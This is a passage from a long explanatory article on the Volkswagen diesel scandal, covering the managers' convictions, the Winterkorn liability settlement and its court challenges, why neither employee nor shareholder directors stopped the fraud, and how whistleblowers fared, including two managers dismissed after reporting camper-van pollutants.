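American prosecutors charged six managers. Good Morning America reported that two of them had allegedly created the device in 2006. All six were believed to live in Germany, though the police arrested one who was visiting the United States.

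The main German trial lasted almost four years, with 175 days of hearings. On 26 May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). It sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison, more than the prosecutors had asked for, and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The former development chief on the Volkswagen brand's board received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. A former department head, the first employee to admit the fraud to the US authorities, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months.

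The court put the damage at about 2.1 billion euros but did not hold all four defendants equally responsible for it. The verdicts were not final, and one defense lawyer announced an appeal.

All four men saw themselves as scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed that others were to blame. He said that many people had developed the engines in a very hierarchical system, and that some who had played key roles had not been charged. Prosecutors had dropped some cases in return for payments, which Schütz indicated his chamber would probably not have done. He also said that witnesses had deliberately given false or vague testimony because they were involved themselves, and that one had lied shamelessly to the court. Such testimony made it unlikely that the trial would show how far up the company knowledge of the fraud had gone.

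Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the four, but the court separated his case because of his health before their trial began in September 2021. His own trial opened in September 2024 and stopped within weeks. He testified as a witness and as a defendant, and firmly denied responsibility. In May 2025 he was 78 and recovering from an accident, and it was unclear whether his trial would continue.

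Stadler was the highest-ranking executive convicted up to then. In 2023 he admitted fraud by negligence and received a fine and a suspended sentence, as AFP reported in Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025). Apart from Winterkorn's case, four trials against 31 defendants in total were still pending in Braunschweig in May 2025. The court planned to begin one of them, against five people, that November.

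### The settlement with Winterkorn

By the end of 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen about 32.2 billion euros. The supervisory board represents the company in claims against its executives, and on 9 June 2021 it settled with Winterkorn for 11.2 million euros. He agreed to pay 7.21 million in two installments and to give up 3.99 million in bonuses still owed to him. He admitted no breach of duty, and Volkswagen promised to cover certain claims that others might bring against him. He had earned about 15 million euros a year between 2012 and 2014.

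Stadler settled for 4.1 million euros, entirely by giving up claims of his own. Most of the money came from the group's board liability insurers, which agreed to pay about 270 million euros. Together the payments came to less than 1 percent of what the scandal had cost. That comparison makes the deal look cheaper for Winterkorn than it was, since Volkswagen accused him only of failures in the last eight weeks before the disclosure, and most of the fraud had taken place before then. His insurance was also limited, with the whole program for 2015 covering at most 500 million euros.

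A German company may waive claims against its board members only after three years, and only if the shareholders agree and holders of a tenth of the capital do not formally object. At the annual meeting on 22 July 2021, more than 99 percent of votes were in favor of the deal. The families' holding company, Lower Saxony and Qatar held about 90 percent of the votes, but the judges in Celle noted that the small shareholders had approved it by a similar margin.

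Those shareholders may have missed that, in the agreement with the insurers, Volkswagen also promised not to pursue about 170 other current and former board members over the affair. These included members of the supervisory board, which had recommended the deal to the shareholders. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Quarterly Update 01/2026* (2026) calls such clauses standard practice, because insurers want to close the whole case when they pay. The supervisory board still had a conflict of interest when it recommended the deal.

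Two shareholder associations challenged the approvals. They considered the sum too low and suspected an attempt to cover up misconduct by other board members. The regional court in Hanover dismissed the suit in October 2022, and the Celle court upheld that decision in November 2023.

On 30 September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice partly reversed the Celle court's ruling. The agenda had described the insurers' agreement only as a settlement with insurers. The judges held that it should have mentioned that the agreement also released others from liability, and that including the full text in the annex was not enough. They declared the shareholders' approval of that agreement void and sent the dispute over the settlements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to Celle.

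The judges rejected the argument that the settlement with Winterkorn was obviously unjustifiable. Courts may check such a settlement for abuse, but they do not normally decide whether the amount is reasonable, so the ruling does not establish whether Winterkorn paid enough. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Volkswagen said its reasons for the deal still applied and that it wanted the same outcome again.

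The company put the matter to its shareholders again on 18 June 2026. The insurers' share had risen to 277.7 million euros because another insurer, Berkshire Hathaway, had joined. This time the agenda stated that the agreement protected current and former members of both boards. The shareholders approved the agreement and confirmed the settlement with Winterkorn.

In July the investors' association SdK, one of the groups behind the first suit, went back to court in Hanover. It wants Volkswagen to disclose Winterkorn's assets because he reportedly earned about 120 million euros at the company (ADVANT Beiten, *D&O and Dieselgate*, 2026). It also argues that large shareholders with seats on the supervisory board used a cheap settlement to protect themselves. *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the association's complaint that the company never properly explained how it calculated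 the sums, what the abandoned claims were worth or who benefits from the release. Volkswagen says it is confident of winning. When Volkswagen sent out the invitation to the June meeting, the Celle court had not yet ruled again on the original settlements.

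## Why could employee directors block plant closures but not the diesel fraud?

In July 2026 Volkswagen's employee directors helped vote down a restructuring plan that threatened four German factories. Chief executive Oliver Blume needed the board's approval for the plan. Employee directors also held half the board's seats between 2006 and 2015, while managers and engineers put illegal software into diesel cars, but did not stop it. As far as the public record shows, nobody asked the board to approve the software.

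That difference explains a lot, but not why no board member looked for wrongdoing. The five main possible explanations are that the board lacked information, that employees shared the gains, that the works council's leaders were too close to management, that staff feared their superiors, and that the owners neglected oversight too.

### How the board voted down Blume's plan

Volkswagen can build far more cars than it sells. Blume wanted to cut capacity by a million, to nine million cars a year, by 2030 and to halve the number of models by 2035, as More and Amann (2026) reported in *VW-Chef Blume muss bei "Zukunftsplan" noch nachbessern*. That could have left four plants without work: Zwickau, Emden, Audi's plant in Neckarsulm and the van plant in Hannover. Together they employ 40,000 people. The plan apparently also included moving the Volkswagen brand and the parts plants into separate companies.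 Press reports collected in dpa-AFX's *Ringen um VWs Zukunft* put the job losses at up to 100,000, twice as many as the company had previously agreed with the employees.

Two people familiar with the supervisory board's 9 July meeting told Reuters that seven members voted for the plan and twelve against. Volkswagen declined to comment on the votes. A source quoted by the Hindustan Times said the seven represented the Porsche and Piëch families and Qatar, and the twelve were the ten employee directors and Lower Saxony's two members. If so, even the employee director in the seat reserved for senior executives voted against the plan. That week the managers' association had signed a joint letter with the works council calling the company's communication "shameful".

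Labor could have blocked the plan without the state's votes, because one shareholder seat was still empty. Susanne Wiegand had given it up shortly before the annual meeting, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *VW-Aufsichtsrat* (2026). Olaf Lies, the state's minister president, had also already said he would not accept a plan built on closing plants. Blume reportedly knew he would lose, so the July version was probably a starting point for negotiation.

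The works council also put pressure on Blume outside the boardroom. Staff protested on the day of the vote, and the council gave him until the end of the next day to tell staff what he planned for their plants and jobs. Volkswagen Betriebsrat's *Blume lässt Ultimatum verstreichen* (2026), from the council's own newspaper, reports that he instead briefed the managers and told them to keep the decisive details to themselves. Volkswagen replied that it kept staff informed through its internal website and an app. The council then announced that Blume would have to answer questions after the summer break at staff meetings, which German law lets a works council call during working hours.

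About 10,000 people came to the Wolfsburg meeting, shortly before the board next met. They booed Blume's opening remarks and held up placards about their jobs. Works council chair Daniela Cavallo told them that Volkswagen "also belongs to us, the employees". Works council leaders have long justified that claim by pointing out that much of the money for the original factory came from unions that Hitler had banned. In the same week, Lies toured the threatened plants.

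### What each side gave up in September

The board unanimously approved a revised plan on 3 September, a day earlier than scheduled. According to Cash.ch's *Volkswagen-Rettungskonzept steht*, on the Wednesday evening the executives discussed a package they had worked out with Lower Saxony. Cavallo and Christiane Benner, the head of IG Metall, then joined, and the talks went on until morning.

| Issue | Plan in July | Decision in September |
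|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Up to 100,000 cuts in total, according to press reports | About 50,000 cuts on top of the 50,000 agreed earlier |
| Four German plants | Could become superfluous | No closure decided, but no competitive new models in sight for them after 2031 to 2034 |
| Separate companies for the Volkswagen brand and the parts plants | Apparently part of the plan | Dropped, according to labor |
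| Models | Half as many by 2035 | About half as many by 2035 |

The employee directors approved roughly the number of job cuts they had rejected in July. El Financiero's *¿Qué pasa con Volkswagen?* (2026) reported that a works council spokesman called the 50,000 figure a planning assumption derived from Volkswagen's profit target, not a fixed goal. He added that existing agreements still rule out compulsory layoffs at Volkswagen until the end of 2030. The employees already had that protection, so it was not a concession by Blume.

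Blume gave up an early decision on the plants and, apparently, the plan to split the business into separate companies, which employees feared would weaken codetermination. Benner and Cavallo said the split had been dropped, but a person close to Volkswagen told the Financial Times that it was still under discussion, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026). Süddeutsche Zeitung's *50 000 Jobs weg* noted that Benner and Cavallo's joint statement listed their successes but left out the 50,000 job cuts. An insider told Reuters that the outcome was very close to what the executives had wanted. In News.at's *Volkswagen stellt Weichen für historischen Konzernumbau*, the car industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer called the result a light version of the plan, with the closures neither decided nor suspended.

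The employees' side had reason to settle. People familiar with the talks had said the executives might call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting, where labor has no votes, if the board refused again. By then a court had also filled the empty seat, so labor once again needed the state's support.

A seat on the board did not stop Volkswagen from canceling ten collective agreements on 30 September, covering matters such as working hours, holidays and allowances, according to inSüdthüringen's *Kriselnder Autobauer*. The same article reports that in October the company said the Volkswagen brand would shed about 12,000 more jobs by 2030, and that in November it demanded two years without a raise. Cavallo then threatened the first real strike in the company's history, according to cash.ch's *Golf-Produktion in Mexiko*. IG Metall cannot call even short warning strikes until its no-strike obligation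 ends on 31 December.

The employee directors have delayed plant closures and may yet prevent them, which is far more than they achieved over the diesel engines. A good explanation of the diesel failure has to fit both the board's behavior in 2026 and the fact that the ten shareholder representatives did not stop the fraud either.

### Did the board lack information?

If employee directors failed to stop the fraud because they did not know about it, they should have acted on the problems they did know about, and the shareholders' directors should have missed the fraud too. The known facts fit this explanation. Supervisory board members say they never discussed the rigged engine. Volkswagen admitted in its guilty plea that managers below the management board had approved the software, and that some of them had ordered engineers to destroy a document about it.

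Withholding information can hurt executives when they need the board's approval. In July the group works council's committee complained that Blume's plan had large gaps and contradictions, and its members on the board could vote no. Managers who need no approval lose nothing by keeping quiet, because directors can't vote against something that is not on the agenda.

Once employee directors know about a problem, they can use the board to learn more. In November 2026 Volkswagen canceled "Gamechanger", a project to prepare the Wolfsburg plant for electric cars by casting large body parts in one piece. Cavallo said the employee representatives were demanding through the supervisory board to know what this meant for staffing and production. *VW stoppt Produktionsprojekt "Gamechanger"* (Amann, 2026) reports that she would not let production of the gasoline and diesel Golf leave Wolfsburg until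 they knew. She knew what to ask because management had promised the project in a wage deal in December 2024. The staff had no such agreement about exhaust software, so they had no promise to check the software against.

In *The Bug At Volkswagen*, Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) blame codetermination itself for part of the board's ignorance of the fraud. In German companies with employee directors, they write, shareholder representatives often do much of the board's work informally with management. The full board may get its papers shortly before a meeting, meet less often, or grow too large to debate anything properly. Their claim is about German companies in general, however. At Volkswagen, employee representatives held half the seats on the executive committee in 2015, so moving decisions out of the full board would not by itself have excluded them.

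The directors' ignorance was also partly a choice. Any single member could have demanded a report on the American diesels, but nobody is on record as having done so. A director could have asked how an inexpensive car met limits that many engineers struggled to meet. The answer might well have been false, since Volkswagen misled American regulators for more than a year after they had seen suspicious road tests. But an executive who lied in a formal report to the board would have risked his job, so he might have asked his engineers harder questions first.

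### Did employees share the gains?

Shared interest, meaning that silence protects the voters' own jobs and pay, fits the difference between 2015 and 2026 well. Blume's plan set managers against the workforce, whereas the diesel cars benefited both through sales, profits and jobs.

The workforce also received a direct share of the profits. German newspapers reported that Volkswagen would pay each employee covered by its company wage agreement a bonus of 7,500 euros for 2011, 7,200 for 2012, 6,200 for 2013 and 5,900 for 2014, a total of 26,800 euros over four years. The bonus fell to 3,950 euros for 2015, the year the fraud came out.

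Those sums came from everything the company sold, and only a small part came from the software. Volkswagen put the software into about 11 million cars, or around 1.3 million a year. If, to use invented figures, cheating saved 300 euros a car, the staff received a tenth of the resulting profit, and 100,000 people shared it, each would have gained 390 euros a year. That seems too little to keep thousands of people quiet. Most workers would have cared more about the jobs that depended on diesel sales than about the bonus.

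Elson and colleagues put more weight on growth than on bonuses. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, wanted Volkswagen to become the world's largest carmaker. Labor and Lower Saxony wanted jobs, and a bigger company employs more people. Because all three wanted growth, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, nobody on the board distrusted management enough to oversee it well.

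This explanation has two problems. First, people can only keep quiet about something they know, and there is no proof that any employee director knew of the software. Shared interest could still have made directors less curious, since few people investigate a success that pays their bonus, but nobody has shown that it did. Second, the fraud badly hurt employees. Elson and colleagues themselves call it a puzzle that the board's factions permitted something so harmful to all of them. It is less puzzling if the factions did not know, or if they knew and expected never to be caught, though the latter would be a much more serious accusation.

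### Were the works council's leaders too close to management?

*Worker Participation, Sustainability and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (2019), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on corporate law edited by Beate Sjåfjell and Christopher Bruner, blames the scandal partly on dictatorial leadership and a cozy relationship between management and labor leaders. According to the chapter, the resulting complacency left executives, shareholders and regulators without proper accountability.

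There is good evidence that works council leaders and management were close. In April 2015 works council chair Bernd Osterloh backed chief executive Martin Winterkorn against Piëch, saying, "Together with him we have written an unprecedented success story," according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary. Volkswagen was paying Osterloh large voluntary bonuses at the time. If that closeness weakened oversight, we would expect the council leaders who received favors to have been more passive than employee directors who received none.

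No public evidence links the payments to silence about diesel engines. Peter Hartz's secret bonuses to Klaus Volkert ended in 2004, and engineers began work on the American software in 2006, so the bonuses cannot have bought silence about it. The bonuses to Osterloh overlap with the later years of the fraud. Volkswagen first paid him one for 2012, the year two managers had the document about the software destroyed, and paid him others while it was misleading American regulators. But he already held a high management rank by then, and the criminal case over the bonuses dealt with whether they were unlawful and whether the managers who approved them knew it. No court has found that he knew about the software.

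The behavior of the other employee directors also suggests that bonuses did not buy the employee side's silence. The criminal case involved four or five favored council members, so at least half of the ten employee directors received none of these bonuses, and they did not raise the alarm either. If money had kept the employee side quiet, these directors should have spoken up, unless they knew nothing.

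A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A council leader who owes much of his income to the executives, and who admires their results, may not ask whether they achieved those results honestly. Osterloh probably would not have described Winterkorn's record as he did if he had doubted it. But his support also made sense for his voters, who had done well under Winterkorn. Wolfgang Porsche, who received no works council bonus, also supported Winterkorn.

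Comparing Osterloh with Cavallo is weak evidence that his large bonuses made him less willing to fight management. She has fought it openly and took office after those bonuses had ended, but Volkswagen was growing in his best years and is shrinking in hers, so she would have had to fight over plants and jobs whatever her pay. The council has also sometimes opposed a chief executive despite close relations with management. In 2005 it joined Piëch in pushing through a head of personnel whom the chief executive did not want.

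### Did staff fear their superiors?

Engineers and their managers are the only people certain to have known about the software. Some of the engineers objected in 2006, but only to their superiors, and the head of engine development overruled them. They may have been afraid to go further, which would explain why, according to the record, knowledge of the software stayed inside the development department and never reached the works council or the board.

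The Cambridge chapter partly supports this explanation. It describes a company with worker-friendly governance at the top and a traditional hierarchy below. A union official could help choose the chief executive, but an engineer still had to obey a department head who wanted to cheat. The judge who convicted four former managers in 2025 also described a very hierarchical system.

Formal protection against dismissal does not seem to have made much difference. Volkswagen must consult its works council, which is unusually powerful, before dismissing anyone. An engineer who refused to work on the software could have asked the council for support, though it had no say over how the company designed its engines. The statement of facts agreed in the American case describes no engineer who did so.

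But the evidence for fear is weaker than the evidence for hierarchy. The engineers who objected in 2006 had the support of their own bosses, and the team was still arguing openly about the project in 2007. The statement does not describe threats against anyone who objected. Ambition, loyalty to the team, or the belief that all carmakers cheated a little would have produced the same silence. Former employees also have a reason to stress the pressure on them, because it makes them look less guilty.

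The staff who booed Blume in Wolfsburg took a much smaller risk than an engineer would have taken by reporting the software. There were 10,000 of them, their elected leader supported them, and everyone in the hall already knew about the job cuts. The engineer would have faced his managers alone, and he might have had to explain his own part in the fraud.

Fear can therefore help explain why the board lacked information, but not why its members failed to ask, since the engineers' department heads had no power over the board.

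### Did the owners neglect oversight too?

At the time of the scandal, the Porsche and Piëch families held 31.5 percent of Volkswagen's capital through their holding company, Qatar held 15.4 percent and Lower Saxony held 12.4 percent. Many American companies, by contrast, have thousands of small shareholders, none of whom gains much by monitoring the executives. Elson and colleagues write that Volkswagen's three large shareholders had so much money at stake that they should have uncovered the misconduct.

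They explain the failure partly by the gap between the families' votes and their money. The families controlled 50.7 percent of Volkswagen's votes, but they owned only the voting half of the holding company's shares, so their own stake in Volkswagen's capital was about 16 percent. Piëch owned a tenth of the holding company, or roughly 3 percent of Volkswagen. If the company lost a billion euros chasing market share, he would lose about 30 million, so he could pursue his ambition mostly with other people's money.

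The argument works better for Piëch than for the families as a whole. The scandal had cost Volkswagen 32.2 billion euros by the end of 2020, and a 16 percent share of that is more than 5 billion. People with that much to lose had a strong reason to prevent the fraud if they had known about it. The families also did not always agree with Piëch. Wolfgang Porsche, for example, voted against him.

Lower Saxony had a different aim, since voters reward a government for high employment. Elson and colleagues think this made the state a poor guardian of legal compliance, and they add that the other directors may have accommodated it to avoid a campaign against them. They found no evidence that German politicians took part in the fraud. They base their claim that the government cared about jobs and did not make compliance a priority on its interests, not on anything its two board members said or did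 about the engines.

The owners' neglect explains why their half of the board was as passive as the employees' half, which the employee-focused explanations leave out. But more attentive owners might still have missed the software, because managers were determined to hide it from them as well as from the employee directors.

### Are employee directors poor monitors?

Elson and colleagues criticize codetermination not only for the growth coalition but also because it may weaken supervision of staff. In a normal company, they argue, the board supervises management, and management supervises the staff. Employee directors help control the managers who are supposed to supervise them, and they may prefer lax supervision because strict supervision catches people who avoid work. The same supervision also catches people who break the law, so a board that weakens it makes illegal acts more likely to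 go unnoticed.

They add other board problems, such as late papers and informal dealing. Each group then bargains for its own aims, and in the words of their summary, "nobody was looking after the common enterprise". The original article says that the families' outsized voting power, the state's role as a shareholder, and codetermination contributed to the failure "in varying degrees", but it does not say how much each one mattered.

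The argument about lax supervision does not fit the diesel case well, because the engineers were not avoiding work and did not need protection from strict managers. Managers approved the illegal software and overruled the engineers who objected. Closer supervision by those same managers would not have stopped the fraud. The company needed someone above them who knew what they had approved.

The shareholder directors are a bigger problem for the theory. All ten had the same right to demand a report as the employee directors, and one of them chaired the board until April 2015. They had no loyalty to the staff, but they also failed to stop the fraud. Elson and colleagues could reply that the employees' presence had weakened the whole board. But if the shareholder directors did much of the board's work informally with management, they should have heard more than the employee directors did. None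 of them has said they learned about the software that way.

Codetermination could still have made things worse. The state and the ten employee directors had enough votes to protect a chief executive they liked, and a chief executive with that protection has less to fear from shareholders who ask awkward questions. Piëch ran into this bloc when he moved against the chief executive in April 2015, but he lost in the executive committee, where his own cousin also opposed him, and he gave no public reason related to diesel engines. Volkswagen had all three of the features Elson and colleagues list, so its case alone can't show how much each was to blame. Comparing it with companies that have only one or two of them would be a better test.

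The Cambridge chapter shares much of their diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion, recommending that workers have more influence at every level of the company to strengthen compliance, innovation and sustainability. The history of the American engine partly supports this, because the first people to object were employees far below the board. If they had been able to take their objection past the head of engine development, someone with the power to stop the project might have heard it. But other engineers wrote and later refined the software. More power for employees helps only if those who object can prevail over colleagues who want the project to succeed.

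### What the evidence shows and what people infer

| Explanation | What the evidence shows | What people infer | Does it cover the shareholders' side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board lacked information | Managers hid the software, and board members deny having known | That no member knew before September 2015 and that members would have acted if they had | Yes |
| Employees shared the gains | Staff received a share of profits, and labor wanted growth and jobs | That this made employee directors less curious or kept them silent | Partly, since owners also wanted profits and the state wanted jobs |
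| Works council leaders were too close to management | Volkswagen paid Osterloh large bonuses, and he backed Winterkorn | That either one affected how he dealt with the diesel engines | No |
| Staff feared their superiors | Engineers objected to their bosses, who overruled them | That fear was what kept them from going further | Only by keeping information from the board |
| Owners neglected oversight | Shareholder representatives did not stop the fraud | That more attentive owners would have found it | Yes |

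Lack of information explains the most, because it fits both halves of the board and both periods and needs the least speculation about motives. The hierarchy in the development department explains how the secret stayed there, and shared interest may explain why nobody on the board was eager to look into a success. Closeness to management is a good reason to distrust the works council's leaders of that time in general, but it explains little of this failure.

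Piëch's claim that he warned the executive committee in spring 2015 is disputed. If it is true, ignorance would no longer explain the members' silence that summer, and the leading explanations would become shared interest and closeness to Winterkorn. The claim covers only the last few months, so it would not show who on the board, if anyone, had known during the nine years before. The committee's minutes and briefing papers might settle the question, but the special audit that could have examined them never took place.

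## Could individual employees raise the alarm instead?

In January 2006, Volkswagen appointed two outside lawyers to take confidential reports from staff. The engineers who objected to the diesel software later that year complained to their own bosses instead, and as far as is publicly known, nobody told the lawyers about it. Years later, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and revealed the software to an American regulator.

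German law has protected some whistleblowers since 2023. Two Volkswagen managers relied on it after reporting suspected pollutants in camper vans, but they lost their jobs and have so far lost most of their court cases.

### The lawyers who took reports

Volkswagen created the ombudsman system in response to the affair over the works council's trips and secret bonuses. Bernd Pischetsrieder, then chief executive, announced it at the end of 2005, according to a copy of the launch statement on the car site TopSpeed. Volkswagen's 2012 annual report dates it to 2006. Its two lawyers were Rainer Buchert and Thomas Rohrbach.

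An employee could tell one of the lawyers what he knew, and the lawyer passed it to the company, without the employee's name if he wished. Staff from internal audit, the legal department and group security then investigated. The lawyer could ask the informant further questions, which the company considered an important advantage over an anonymous letter, according to VWGazette's *Volkswagen Establishes New Structures to Combat Corruption* (2006).

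Few people used it, in a group with more than 500,000 employees.

| Year | Reports passed on by the ombudsmen | Cases reported directly to the anti-corruption officer or head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46 | 64 |
| 2013 | 30 | 65 |
| 2015 | 79 | 111 |

Volkswagen had designed the system to catch corruption. In his letter to staff, Pischetsrieder wrote about bribery and the self-seeking behavior of a few individuals. The diesel engineers were not taking bribes, so someone worried about exhaust software could easily have thought that the lawyers dealt with something else. Volkswagen's report for 2013 still described the system as one for breaches "particularly regarding corruption". The report for 2015 described it much more broadly and included ethical misconduct.

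The reports also went back into the company, where the legal department helped to investigate them. From 2007 Winterkorn oversaw both that department and the developers, so an engineer might have doubted that an investigation of the developers would be independent.

The people who knew most about the software had helped build or hide it. Volkswagen promised not to punish anyone for making a report, but that promise did not cover the informant's own misconduct. Since the head of engine development had approved the software, an engineer could tell himself that the company already knew.

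Outside reviewers did not notice these weaknesses. In 2012 independent experts assessed the design of Volkswagen's compliance system and called it effective and efficient, but they could learn little from the design about whether people would use the system to report their own bosses.

### Warnings about the engines

In September 2015 German newspapers reported two early warnings. Bosch, which made the engine control units, had reportedly told Volkswagen in 2007 that using Bosch's test software in cars on the road would be illegal. A Volkswagen technician had reportedly warned about illegal emissions practices in 2011. Neither warning stopped the project. Bosch had its own interest in having warned Volkswagen, and in 2019 it paid a fine of 90 million euros in Germany for its part in the affair.

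Volkswagen said in 2016 that staff had put another warning, a memo about the American road tests, into Winterkorn's weekend mail in May 2014, but that there was no record of whether he had read it.

The disclosure that worked was made outside the company. In August 2015 supervisors in Germany gave employees instructions for a meeting with California's regulator. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's guilty plea, one employee ignored the instructions and explained that the cars treated their emissions differently on the road and on the test rollers. By then the regulators had pressed Volkswagen for more than a year and were refusing to approve its next models, so he was confirming a suspicion more than raising an alarm, but he still told them what the company had hidden since 2006.

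### The offer of November 2015

Two months after the scandal broke, Herbert Diess, who ran the Volkswagen brand, promised in a letter that employees who told the investigators what they knew by 30 November would not be dismissed or sued for damages, but the company could not protect them from prosecutors. About 50 people came forward.

The amnesty offer covered only staff under collective wage agreements, the group IG Metall negotiates for, and excluded managers. Volkswagen therefore didn't have to forgive the people who had approved the software, but those people could have said how senior the people who knew about it were.

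Fear of losing their jobs seems to have kept some people quiet, since more came forward under a short guarantee than had contacted the ombudsmen in most years. But the guarantee came when the fraud was already public and an investigation was likely to find them anyway, so it is unclear how many would have spoken in 2007 under the same promise.

Volkswagen was less consistent with employees it had not promised to protect. In July 2019 the Braunschweig labor court ordered it to take back a manager who had worked on the software and later helped destroy evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Ordered to Re-Hire Engineer Fired in Diesel-Emission Scandal* (2019). The company's leaders had discussed her role in 2015, promoted her in 2017 and fired her in 2018. From that record, an employee deciding whether to confess could have predicted little about how the company would respond.

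### What the American monitor changed

Volkswagen had to accept a monitor under its plea agreement. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, started in the role in 2017 and also audited the company's compliance with a civil settlement. That settlement required Volkswagen to separate the staff who test and certify cars from those who develop them, and to have cars tested on the road. These rules would have made the original fraud harder even if every engineer had kept quiet.

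In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen's compliance program was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations of anti-fraud and environmental laws. His certification covered the program as a whole and could not guarantee how managers would treat an employee who brought them bad news.

Today a Central Investigation Office runs the whistleblower system. Employees, suppliers and outsiders can report anonymously. An outside ombudsman also still takes reports and passes them to Volkswagen after a first check. According to Škoda, he is Rainer Buchert, one of the original two ombudsmen.

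### Two managers and a camper van

Volkswagen builds the Grand California camper from its Crafter van. According to taz's *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz zieht nicht*, the fullest account of the case, an internal audit report of December 2018 found that the camper's plastic high roof gave off worrying amounts of benzene, styrene and formaldehyde. Production began in April 2019 anyway. Some buyers complained of headaches and nausea. Volkswagen later advised owners to air the vehicle thoroughly, and from 2022 it sealed the roof.

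The two managers belonged to Volkswagen's upper management circle and worked in a unit that had grown out of the diesel scandal task force and was meant to uncover misconduct. They found the pollutant readings and gaps in many material data sheets, which they considered breaches of supply chain and chemicals law. Between 2022 and April 2023 they reported this to their direct superior and the management board. They also criticized how the company had treated the first buyers, whom it could have protected by reacting earlier.

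After that, they say, the company froze them out. Their unit disappeared from the phone directory and got no more work. Their lawyer said they sat in their offices every day with nothing to do. Volkswagen replied that it had always planned to dissolve the unit once it had finished its work on the diesel affair.

In summer 2024 they wrote through their lawyer to the Federal Office of Justice, the financial regulator BaFin, the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the state criminal police. In November Volkswagen locked them out of its SAP business software, and they sued for about 4 million euros each in lost earnings, lost pension and damages for suffering. In summer 2025 the broadcaster ZDF reported on the vans and quoted internal test reports. Volkswagen concluded that the managers had leaked them and dismissed both.

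Volkswagen denies ever retaliating and says the vapors never endangered anyone's health. It says all measured values were below current thresholds and the substances evaporate over time. According to promobil's *Schadstoffwerte im VW Grand California*, the test report quoted by ZDF found benzene at 35 times and styrene at 15 times the Federal Environment Agency's hazard values, and rated a health risk as sufficiently probable. There are no strict legal limits for the air inside vehicles, so the two sides can judge the same vapors by different standards. The Federal Motor Transport Authority found no current danger to road traffic, but it has no power to judge whether the older vans harmed anyone's health. Prosecutors in Braunschweig opened an investigation in autumn 2025.

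### Why the police were the wrong address

The Whistleblower Protection Act (*Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*) took effect on 2 July 2023. It protects employees who report certain breaches to an internal reporting office or to a designated external one, such as those at the Federal Office of Justice and BaFin. The state criminal police are not among these offices.

In February 2026 the Braunschweig labor court ruled in the first manager's case. It held that passing company information to the police fell outside the act and seriously breached his duty to consider his employer's interests, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Aktie etwas höher* (2026). It therefore upheld his dismissal with notice. Volkswagen had also dismissed him without notice, but the court declared that dismissal invalid because the company had missed the two-week deadline. He has appealed.

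A closed list of offices limits who sees an employer's secrets and sends reports to people whose job is to assess them. But it can lead to odd results. An employee who suspects a crime will naturally think of the police, and in this case going to them contributed to a manager losing his job, although he had also written to offices that the law does recognize.

The court later awarded back pay because of the missed deadline. On 23 September it ordered Volkswagen to pay the first manager about 200,000 euros, the salary for the time between the two dismissals, according to wallstreet-online's *VW muss gekündigtem Manager rund 200.000 Euro zahlen* (2026). In November the second manager won about 300,000 euros on the same basis, for roughly a year. In both cases the court rejected Volkswagen's demand for about 380,000 euros in legal fees. It also refused to make the managers tell Volkswagen exactly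 what they had reported, according to Rhein-Zeitung (2026). That refusal may matter more to future whistleblowers than the money, because an employer who can force such a disclosure can find out what the authorities know. Volkswagen disagrees with the November ruling and plans to appeal.

### The failed claim for damages

The managers' larger claim was that Volkswagen had punished them for reporting. The Braunschweig court dismissed it in June 2025, and the regional labor court in Hanover rejected their appeals on 29 May 2026. Heuking's *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026) summarizes the reasons from the court's press release. The managers had made their internal reports before the act took effect, and had made them only to their superiors, as their contracts required, rather than through the internal reporting channels. They had also failed to show that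 Volkswagen retaliated or that retaliation caused them a loss. According to trend's *Ex-Manager mit Millionenklage gegen VW gescheitert*, the presiding judge said they had not proved that they were entitled to the promotions they missed.

Their lawyer had argued that the law should protect them because the retaliation and some of their reports came after July 2023. Volkswagen accused them of using the law to get a higher severance payment. The regional court allowed a further appeal, and the case is now before the Federal Labor Court.

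If the ruling stands, the part about reports to superiors will have the widest effect. These two employees were paid to look for misconduct, and the court treated their reports to their bosses as ordinary work. An employee in a compliance or safety unit who tells his manager about a danger would then have less protection than a colleague who reports it through the whistleblower website.

If an employee suffers a disadvantage after making a report protected by the act, the employer must normally show that the report was not the reason. The Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) limited this rule in a case involving another company, *Urteil vom 4. Dezember 2025* (2025). The disadvantage must result from the report itself, so it is not enough for an employee to claim that his employer acted against him because he had learned of a breach. The act may therefore not protect an employee whose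 company sidelines him before he reports the breach.

### What one employee can do and a council cannot

An employee can raise the alarm without a majority or a seat on a board. Employees often have facts that directors lack, and they can take them to an authority with the power to investigate, even if the works council's leaders are too close to management. A left-wing critic of Volkswagen argued in LabourNet (2016) that the council and IG Metall did not oppose top management but secured the company's interests among the staff. That claim is too sweeping, given the fights over plant closures, but an engineer who believed it would not have gone to the council. Managers also cannot easily buy employees' silence without knowing who has the facts.

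But an individual cannot make anyone act. As far as is publicly known, the managers' internal reports did nothing for the first buyers. The investigation and the customers' lawsuits came only after ZDF's broadcast, whoever supplied the documents. A single employee also bears the consequences alone, which in this case were a lost career and years of lawsuits against a company that can afford them.

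Elected representatives have protections and powers that an individual employee lacks. German law gives works council members special protection against dismissal, so they can raise a problem every month without having to prove in court that anyone punished them for it. Employee directors can also demand reports and vote against plans, but only on matters they know about.

Individual reports and staff representation could work together. If one of the engineers who objected in 2006 had told an employee director, that director would have known what to ask the executives. The current law does little to encourage this. It protects reports made to designated offices, and if telling a superior does not count, informally telling a works council member probably doesn't either.

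## Do companies with employee directors behave better or worse?

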